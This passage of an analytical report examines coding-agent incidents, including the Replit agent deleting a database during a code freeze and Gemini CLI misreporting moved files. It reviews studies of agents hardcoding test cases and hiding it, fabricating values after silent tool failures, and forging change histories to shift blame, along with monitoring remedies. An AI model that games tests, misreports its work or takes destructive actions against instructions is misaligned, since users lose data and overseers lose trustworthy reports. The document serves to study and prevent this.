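Ignorance is rarely the explanation for these models, because they had registered the problem. A lie also requires an aim to mislead, and one of Ozer and Nti's follow-up tests is some evidence against that. They added a sentence telling the agent that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, and seven models then did not cheat in any of 280 further episodes, though they could still have cheated and hidden it. The agents seem to have been choosing between two instructions, and without the extra sentence several of them chose the tests. That would explain why they wrote special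 cases into the code, but it doesn't excuse leaving them out of the report.

The measured rate of disclosure also depends on how researchers count it. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar test on 44 model versions, with 60 episodes each. The agents cheated in 1,700 episodes, and in 982 of those they wrote the contradictory test's input into the code as a special case. A keyword search of the final reports found disclosure of the conflict in 19% of cheating episodes. A correction based on a closer reading of a sample raised that estimate to about 51%, plus or minus roughly 13 points. The corrected figure for honest episodes was 83%.

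These results can't be applied to Lemkin's agent, which ran on Claude models from 2025. Results also vary among newer Claude models, so the company behind an agent is evidently a poor guide to how honestly it reports. In the coding tasks of Xu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 had the highest deception rates of nine models, at 22.2% and 20.4%, while GPT-5.6-Sol had the lowest, at 1.6%. Their tasks and model versions differed from Ozer and Nti's, and they had another model judge what counted as deceptive.

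The two studies also had conflicting results on pressure, which matter for Lemkin's theory that the model starts to cheat when asked for the same thing a second time. Xu and colleagues gave each task in a neutral version and in one that added pressure, a reward, an opportunity to deceive or conflicting goals. Deception in coding rose for all nine models in the second version, to 68.1% for Claude Sonnet 5. Ozer and Nti told some agents that they had failed repeatedly, which is closer to what happened to Lemkin, and found no significant effect after correcting for multiple comparisons. His theory remains plausible, but the experiment closest to testing it gives it little support.

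### Failures that a tool does not report

Gemini CLI's false statements raise a different question about what a model does with a tool's response. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested this mainly on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller relative of the model in Gupta's session. They had the model look up values such as an account balance with a tool set up never to return a usable one. Sometimes the tool reported an error, and sometimes it reported success but returned a useless value, such as a blacked-out or garbled one.

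With a system prompt like those companies use, the model never answered dishonestly when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% of its answers were dishonest when the tool reported success and returned a blacked-out value. In those dishonest answers, the model usually presented a value the tool had not supplied.

This fits the view that Gupta's `mkdir` ended with an exit code of 0. If the command had failed, the model would have received an error, which models of this family usually report. A success code with the folder in the wrong place resembles the second situation, where the tool's output looks fine and the model has to detect that something is missing. This is only modest evidence, because looking up a balance is much simpler than reorganizing a folder, and the larger model might behave differently.

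Sethi and colleagues also counted answers in which the model blamed a rule or limit that did not exist. Gemini CLI's remark about "security constraints" belongs to this type, though it was true of some of the agent's tools. Such answers were rare on the main set of 688 questions, with about a dozen under a neutral prompt and one under the company-style prompt.

An added instruction required the model to state whether the retrieval had worked, OK or FAILED, before answering, and the dishonest share fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. The model had the same evidence as before, so the instruction apparently helped by giving it a set place to report a failure.

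*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that suggest the same. The researchers trained a small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles with the same procedure, rewarding it only for correct solutions. The 20 versions solved similar shares of the puzzles, between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Inserting a message into the text that the attempt was wrong did not make the admissions more consistent. Supplying the opening words of a failure report had a larger effect.

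These were small models working on puzzles, so the figures are weak evidence about coding agents. But the experiment shows that having evidence of failure and reporting it are separate steps, and that training can fail to make the second reliable. Inattention is therefore a serious possible explanation for the statements in the "contradicted" group.

Sometimes an agent's own command removes evidence of a problem. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which the agent ran a code checker but kept only the lines containing the word "Checked", which left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported that everything was clean. A later check found a formatting error and showed that the checker could print the same line alongside warnings. Something similar may have happened with Lemkin's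 tests, and nobody can rule it out without the tool output.

### What an elicited confession is worth

The blogger Sean Goedecke noticed how hard Lemkin had pressed the Replit agent. In *Do not yell at the language model*, he argues that forcing a model to admit a mistake is a really bad idea.

Sceptics hold that a model in this position writes what an accused person would write. The AI Weirdness post *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* reports that ChatGPT apologized when accused of having urged a startup, a month earlier, to hire a giraffe as its chief executive, although no such conversation had taken place. *Chatbot apologies*, by the philosophers Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, argues that chatbots produce apologies because they echo the kinds of things that humans say, and that they may not be capable of apologizing at all.

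Unlike ChatGPT in the giraffe conversation, which had no record to consult, a coding agent such as Lemkin's usually has its earlier commands and their output in its context. The other side of the argument relies on the agent's ability to reread them.

Yang and colleagues provide some evidence for it. They collected real coding sessions in which a user challenged the agent's report and the agent conceded, and they compared 395 of the disputed claims with the records of the work. Most of these admissions had a factual basis. For 339 of the claims, the records showed a specific error or a gap in the evidence, and for the other 56 they were inconclusive.

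The sample is biased in the agents' favor, though, because Yang and colleagues started from claims that other researchers had already marked as inaccurate, and users tend to complain when they have just seen something break. The study therefore can't show how often agents confess to faults they didn't commit.

The researchers also checked 435 reports from separate sessions, whether or not a user had complained, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records of the work behind them. When asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of the ones the researchers had marked. With a guide to the common types of error, it caught 87%, and about nine in ten of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. A reader with no memory of doing the work could therefore find most of the false claims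 by going through the record.

If that is so, the agent that ran the commands is no better placed to report them than another model would be. Lemkin could have given the same conversation to a different model and asked it to list every command that touched the database. The answer would probably have been at least as good, without the talk of panic or the score of 95. The models of July 2025 were weaker than GPT-6 Astra, but finding one `db:push` in a log is not hard.

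Models sometimes confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detection, asked models about bad habits that nobody had trained into them. Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four of these habits in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. One of the habits was inventing citations, which many language models do without any special training, so a few of these confessions may have been true. The gap between the models is still large enough that how much weight a confession deserves depends on which model made it.

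Motives are harder, because the record may not contain them. Recent experiments on whether models have special knowledge of themselves disagree:

- *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that when models predicted their own behaviour in nine tests, they did no better than when they answered the same questions about AI agents in general. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own did.
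- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes two small models that researchers trained to predict one model's behaviour. The model that was predicting itself had no advantage over the other.
- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped to predict its other answers. The explanation helped more than one written by an outside model that had given the same answer, even when the outside model was stronger.

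The third result suggests that models may have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But all three results concern predictions, not an agent's reasons for running a particular command the previous evening. They give little reason to believe that the Replit agent "panicked" or lied "on purpose".

*Strangers to Themselves* also found that models tend to flatter themselves and understate the harmful things they would do. Lemkin's agent did the reverse, eventually calling its conduct a catastrophe. The most likely reason is that the questions were different. Models tend to answer neutral questions about their future behaviour favourably and to confess when accused, so a user can learn little about the agent from the tone of either response.

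Training can make admissions more reliable, within limits. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer to a school-level question and admitted it when asked. In the other half, it gave a correct answer and confirmed it. They tested the model before and after this training on longer tasks, with instructions to pursue an objective, such as booking only one airline's flights regardless of price, and keep it secret. Before the training, the model always denied having a secret objective. Afterwards, it nearly always admitted having one, and almost never claimed to have one when it didn't.

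However, the trained model described what its instructions told it to do, whether or not it had succeeded. It had become better at reporting text in its context. A Replit agent with this training might have named the push command in its first message, but the training would not have made its explanation of why it ran the command any more trustworthy.

### What agents said after later deletions

Coding agents have continued to delete things, and users still publish what the agents tell them. Two cases from 2026 allow a rough comparison.

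On July 21, 2026, a user of Google's Antigravity, a tool that lets an agent run commands on the user's computer, lost most of the contents of a C: drive. The user had told the agent to stop a download job, delete the working folders from that session and start again. According to *CRITICAL BUG*, the user's report on Google's developer forum, the agent then wrote that it had just reviewed its log and realized what it had done. It named the command, `rmdir /s /q \`, and explained that Windows had read the backslash as the root of the drive.

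That is a better account than Gupta got. The command is consistent with the damage, because `/s /q` deletes everything below the named folder without asking for confirmation. The agent also told the user to turn the computer off at once so that Windows would not overwrite the deleted files, to look for copies in OneDrive from another device, and to try recovery software. This was sensible advice, and the user recovered most of the files from cloud storage.

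The message was still inconsistent. It called the deletion permanent and the damage irreparable, and said disk recovery was the "ONLY" way to get the files back just before it suggested OneDrive. The agent reproached itself as much as Gemini CLI had, writing "total, absolute incompetence" where Gemini CLI wrote "gross incompetence". The thread doesn't include a full log, so it is unclear whether the agent wrote this unprompted or after the user complained.

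In the second case, Jer Crane, the maker of a software product called PocketOS, was using the code editor Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds, with one request to the hosting company. "When asked to explain itself", the agent listed the safety rules it had broken.

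This closely resembles Lemkin's experience. The confession came in answer to a question, and broken rules are the easiest thing for an agent to confess to, since the rules are usually written in its context. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to treat the details with caution, because some of them came from the chatbot, and added that the data was eventually recovered. In a forum discussion of the post, one reader objected to the word "confess" and wrote that "you might as well say 'my tarot deck confessed to me'". Another thought the word was accurate enough for an agent that had, by whatever process, listed the rules it broke.

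The Antigravity agent was more accurate than Gemini CLI about the cause and much more helpful about recovery. Whether it spoke up sooner is unknown, and Crane's agent explained itself only when asked. Two cases would be too few to show improvement even if both had gone well, especially since users choose which messages to publish and the most abject ones attract the most readers.

Coding agents could also admit mistakes promptly in 2025. In the discussion of Gupta's post on frontpage, a programmer pasted part of a transcript in which Claude was supposed to remove one unused function but deleted the whole file. Before the programmer said anything, Claude wrote, "Oops! I made a mistake. Let me restore the file", and ran a command that brought the file back. Agents have still given bad reports since then. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* lists 53 incidents of forged evidence, including one in which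 an agent that had caused a crash invented a history of code changes that shifted the blame.

Only systematic counts could show a real trend. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis by Tang and others of more than 20,000 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the agents' misbehaviour. That share could have grown because other misbehaviour became rarer, so it doesn't show that the self-reports got worse.

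## How Replit and Google responded

Replit answered Lemkin publicly within two days of his complaint, and by early September 2025 it had released most of what it promised. Google is not known to have answered Gupta.

### What Masad promised

NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reproduces much of Masad's July 20 post on X. He wrote that Replit had spent the weekend starting to separate development databases from production databases, "to prevent this categorically". Staging environments, where customers can try a new version of an app before releasing it, would follow. He pointed to the existing one-click restore, said that the agent had lacked the right internal documentation, and announced that Replit was working on a mode for planning and chat only. He linked that mode to Lemkin's complaints about the freeze, writing, "We heard the 'code freeze' pain loud and clear," according to Fortune.

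Masad also promised Lemkin a refund "for the trouble". The amount isn't known, though Lemkin had counted more than $600 in extra charges by July 17.

The post was frank about the deletion but said much less about the agent's false statements. Missing documentation could explain only what the agent had told Lemkin about rollback. The passages quoted in the press don't mention the invented people or the test reports, which Lemkin had been complaining about for longer. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs reports that a company spokesperson later blamed "hallucinations", but the same article gets the story of the fake users wrong, so the remark needs a better source.

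Masad's last promise was a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". It is unclear whether Replit ever published one. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), from a site that summarizes company blogs, lists seven Replit posts for that month, and none of them is a postmortem. Two were responses to the incident:

- On July 21, Replit announced the separate databases in a post of 475 words, summarized in Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*.
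- On July 29, it published 589 words that mentioned Lemkin's case by name. To judge by Plushcap's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, that post was a list of product changes and did not reconstruct what had happened in his sessions.

Replit had been more forthcoming about an earlier error. On July 13 it published 1,814 words about its new pricing, including a billing mistake on July 11 that affected about 6% of paying users. Replit may have published a postmortem of the deletion after July or given one to Lemkin privately.

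The other possible source of an explanation is Fast Company's exclusive interview with Masad, whose headline promised "what really happened". The article's opening, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, plays the incident down as "not a catastrophic software failure" and warns that vibe coders might overestimate or misunderstand what agents can do. Briefly's *Replit CEO*, a news aggregator's summary, attributes the deletion to the agent panicking and violating its instructions, which repeats the agent's own confession. If the article's explanation goes no further, it adds an interview with someone well placed to know the cause, but no new evidence.

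### What each change addressed

Most of Replit's changes made destructive actions less likely or recovery easier, rather than making the agent's account of events more reliable.

| Date | Change | What it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| July 21, 2025 | Separate development and production databases, in beta for new apps | Destructive action |
| August 1, 2025 | Agent can consult Replit's documentation | False account of rollback |
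| August 8, 2025 | Suggestions about when to roll back | Recovery |
| September 5, 2025 | Plan mode, in which the agent changes no code | Destructive action |
| September 10, 2025 | Agent 3, which tests the apps it builds | Faulty apps, and indirectly false test reports |
| By June 2026 | Point-in-time restore offered separately for production databases | Recovery |

### Keeping the agent away from live data

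Replit released the separate databases first, and they are its most important change. Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents, noted that they were available by the Monday after Masad's post. Replit planned to move existing apps over automatically, and heise reported that the company expected the change to reach all its users within weeks.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify a production database but can read a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. Software enforces this restriction, so it works even if the agent ignores an instruction or misreports what it has done. Lemkin wanted this kind of protection. According to heise, he warned on X a few days after the incident that agents cannot be trusted "by design" and that users should be completely sure which data an agent can touch, because it will touch that data.

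SaaStr wrote that the new arrangement would have prevented the deletion "entirely". But separating the databases would have protected only records in a published version of Lemkin's app, and nobody has reported whether he had published one. Replit creates the production database when a customer publishes an app. Before that, the project's records are in the development database, which the agent is free to change. Lemkin's app was still weeks from release, though he may have published a trial version. If he hadn't, his records of 1,206 executives would be in the development database even under today's rules, and the same `db:push` could empty it. Masad and Lemkin both called the lost database "production", but that doesn't settle whether the app had been published.

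Publishing is also a way for the agent's changes to reach live data. When a customer publishes a new version, Replit applies any changes in the structure of the development database to the production one. Suppose the agent has replaced the executives table with one called contacts while rewriting a page. At publication, Replit asks the customer whether contacts is the old table under a new name:

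- If the customer confirms the rename, the 1,206 live records survive under the new name.
- If the customer doesn't, Replit treats contacts as a new table and drops the old one, along with its records.

This is still much safer than a line in replit.md. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the customer try the new version on a temporary copy of the production environment, and changes nothing until the customer approves. But someone who can't read code may not know what a question about renaming a table means and would naturally ask the agent, which makes the approval only as reliable as the agent's answer.

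So the separation does prevent an agent in development from deleting a published app's data on its own, as Masad said it would. It doesn't protect the data of an unpublished app, or stop a deletion that the customer approves by mistake.

### Lemkin's objection about the freeze

Replit released plan mode on September 5, about seven weeks after the deletion (Replit, 2025). In this mode the agent can answer questions, discuss an app's design and list tasks. The customer switches to build mode to have the agent carry out the tasks. Plushcap's *Introducing Plan Mode* describes plan mode as preventing the agent from modifying code. According to a later Tessl article, Anthropic had already added a plan mode to Claude Code in June, a month before Lemkin lost his data.

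While Replit was still building the feature, SaaStr wrote that plan mode would have let the team keep asking the agent questions during the freeze, but that "this wouldn't seem to truly enforce code freezes". SaaStr thought a true freeze had been impossible within Replit's architecture and that all vibe coding platforms had the same problem.

The objection is partly right. If Lemkin had left the project in plan mode on the evening of July 17, and the mode blocked database commands as well as code edits, it would have stopped the agent from running the push while he was away, which his written instruction failed to do. But once the customer returns to build mode to fix one small thing, the agent can change everything else too. A freeze in the usual sense applies to the project, so any attempt to alter a frozen file or table would fail in any mode until a person lifted the freeze. SaaStr asked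 for something like this when it called for "immutable deployment controls" that no agent could bypass.

Separate databases now give published apps some of that protection. Later work in development doesn't directly alter the live data, and changes to the live database's structure require the customer's approval. A customer can freeze that structure by not publishing. The development database, where Lemkin was working, still has no comparable lock.

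Despite that objection, Lemkin told Fortune that the changes were "good, important steps on a journey". He said vibe-coded apps would eventually be ready for many commercial uses but were "not quite there today".

### Recovery, and its new limits

Replit could already restore databases in July 2025, so the useful improvement was to make customers aware of this. Replit's release notes, *August 8, 2025* (2025), announced recommendations about when to roll back a project's code. Such a prompt might have led Lemkin to the rollback sooner by making recovery seem routine. However, the notes don't mention databases, and Lemkin had lost his database.

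Now that Replit has split the database in two, each part is recovered differently. According to Replit's data recovery page, rolling back to a checkpoint never affects the production database. To recover that database, customers use point-in-time restore, which can return it to any second within a set period. They can also view the old records before restoring anything, without changing the database.

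The agent can't edit production data, but a published app can, and the agent wrote the app. Suppose a faulty feature empties the executives table at 9:40 on Monday morning and the customer notices on Thursday. The customer can open the history at 9:39 on Monday, see that all 1,206 records are there, and restore the database to that moment. This has two drawbacks:

- The restore replaces everything in the live database, so it also removes whatever users added between Monday and Thursday. Replit lets the customer go back further afterwards "but not forward", so anyone who wants those three days of records has to save them elsewhere first.
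- The restore leaves the code alone, which means the faulty feature is still running and could empty the table again. To fix both, the customer has to restore the database, roll the code back to a matching checkpoint and publish again.

The period is seven days by default. Customers on the more expensive plans can extend it to 28 days, and any customer can shorten it to six hours or turn the feature off. In the example, a customer who had chosen six hours to save on storage could not recover Monday's data on Thursday.

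Replit also offers daily backups on its paid plans, and these backups don't depend on that period. But Replit archives a production database after 24 hours without use and skips its backups until something connects to it again. Restoring a backup doesn't delete the data it replaces, but the customer needs Replit's support staff to recover that data.

Whether lost data can be restored now depends on which of the two databases held it, how long ago it was lost, and which settings the customer chose. An agent asked about a restore therefore has more to check than it did in July 2025.

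### The documentation and the rollback claim

Replit announced in *August 1, 2025* (2025) that the agent had access to all of the company's documentation and could answer questions about Replit's features. Of the changes Masad had promised, only this one addressed something the agent had said. It would probably have corrected the agent's claim that rollback did not cover databases, since Replit's guide said that it did.

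It would have helped less with the claim that the agent had destroyed every version of the database, because whether that was true depended on the history of Lemkin's own project.

The lack of documentation may also be a weaker excuse than it sounded, because the agent may have been able to search the web for Replit's public guide to rollbacks. At the start of July, Replit had added web search as an option that users could turn on for a single request. On July 14, four days before Lemkin reported the deletion, it announced that the agent could search when it needed information, such as the documentation for another company's software. Plushcap's summaries of Replit's two posts about search don't make clear whether users still had to turn it on by then, and nobody has reported whether Lemkin had.

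Replit seems to have recognized that an agent with access to documentation might still not consult it. The July 29 post described an agent that was better at referring to the documentation before it responded, and SaaStr called the new access "mandatory". But SaaStr wrote only that the agent would "presumably" now describe the recovery options accurately.

The documentation also has to be correct. According to Replit's checkpoints page in June 2026, a rollback left the database unchanged unless the customer selected an extra option. By December, the data recovery page listed the development database among the things a rollback restores to an earlier state. An agent relying on the June page could assure a customer that a rollback would leave the data alone, and a customer who believed it could lose a day's records. The false assurance would be harder for the customer to doubt than one the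 agent made up, because it would have a source.

### Were the test reports ever addressed?

None of the measures in Masad's post or in the summary of the July 29 post addressed false reports about tests. The closest measure came with the agent's next version, Agent 3, which Replit (2025) announced on September 10.

Agent 3 tests the apps it builds. In a December 15 post summarized by Plushcap (2025), Replit explained that the main agent starts a second agent, called a subagent, just for the testing. The subagent checks both what a user sees and what happens behind the page. Replit also wrote on its blog that month about "Potemkin" features, which only appear to work. Lemkin had complained about such features for much of July, though there is no sign that Replit developed the testing because of him.

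This kind of testing would have caught some of what went wrong in Lemkin's project. If the app contained the counting function that always returns 2, a subagent might choose Boston, see the number 2 above an empty list of contacts, and report a fault. The subagent would also have had to try the components that Lemkin's agent said were almost all working.

The tester would have been much less useful for catching the invented people. Without a record of SaaStr's real contacts, it couldn't distinguish them from a list of 4,000 fictional ones. The substitute matching algorithm could also have passed if its matches looked plausible. Replit's documentation now warns customers that development data can include test accounts and sample records, and advises them to copy it into production only if it is safe to use there. That advice is sound, but customers need to know which records are real to follow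 it.

Better testing also doesn't guarantee honest reporting. If the main agent writes the final message, it can still leave out the subagent's findings, just as the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested often left out the gaps in their reviews. Showing the customer the subagent's results directly would be more reliable than asking the main agent to summarize them.

The accuracy of an agent's reports matters more now that it can work alone for longer. According to Plushcap, the testing raised that time from 20 minutes to more than 200. Lemkin saw his agent's work often enough to catch problems several times in a week, but a user who returns after three hours has to trust a single message about far more work.

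SaaStr had asked for a stricter platform that refuses to deploy an app without thorough tests and sets rules for their quality. This would help only if someone other than the agent wrote or checked the tests, because an agent that can hardcode a result can also write a test that the result passes.

Another possibility is to have a separate model watch the agent. *Replit's Architecture Behind Secure Agent Work* (Chávez, 2026) cites a recommendation from Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, that companies add "a second set of eyes" to monitor their agents. Chávez is writing about security, but a monitor with access to the logs could also compare the agent's reports with its commands, as GPT-6 Astra did for Yang and colleagues.

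### Google's silence

Google is not known to have commented publicly on Gupta's lost files. No comment from the company or reply from Gemini CLI's maintainers has turned up in the press coverage. A maintainer may have replied to Gupta's GitHub post, but ITPro described the post as deleted, and any reply would have disappeared with it.

A patch for Gemini CLI fixed a separate security flaw and was unrelated to Gupta's report. It is easy to mistake for a response because the OECD's database of AI incidents combines the flaw and the report in one entry.

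Gemini CLI switched from cmd.exe to PowerShell in October 2025. If misread quotation marks did send Gupta's files to the C: drive, the switch may have removed the fault, though there's no indication that Google made the switch for that reason.

The switch wouldn't have made the agent's reports more accurate. Google could have improved their accuracy by having the shell tool return the full path of the folder it was working in, or by having the agent list the destination after a move, the check Gupta recommended. Google is not known to have made either change in response to Gupta's report, or to have linked any change in Gemini CLI's checkpoints or sandbox to it.

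Google had less reason to respond than Replit did. Lemkin was a paying customer with a large audience, and his data was on Replit's servers. Gupta was trying out an open-source program on his own computer, and he soon found his files. Finding them didn't explain why the agent had falsely confessed, but it removed most of the pressure on Google to do so.

### Who discloses incidents

Both incidents became public because the users wrote about them, and Replit confirmed its part only after Lemkin's posts had spread. Less prominent customers got less attention. When a user called conventional-tan reported an empty database, the report led only to a thread on a support forum.

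Some vendors now publish cases themselves. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents of its agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026. A company that chooses which cases to publish can leave out the embarrassing ones, but it has evidence that users lack. It can use its logs to establish which commands ran, in what order and with what output, and what text the model had received when it wrote each message, whereas a user's screenshot shows only the message.
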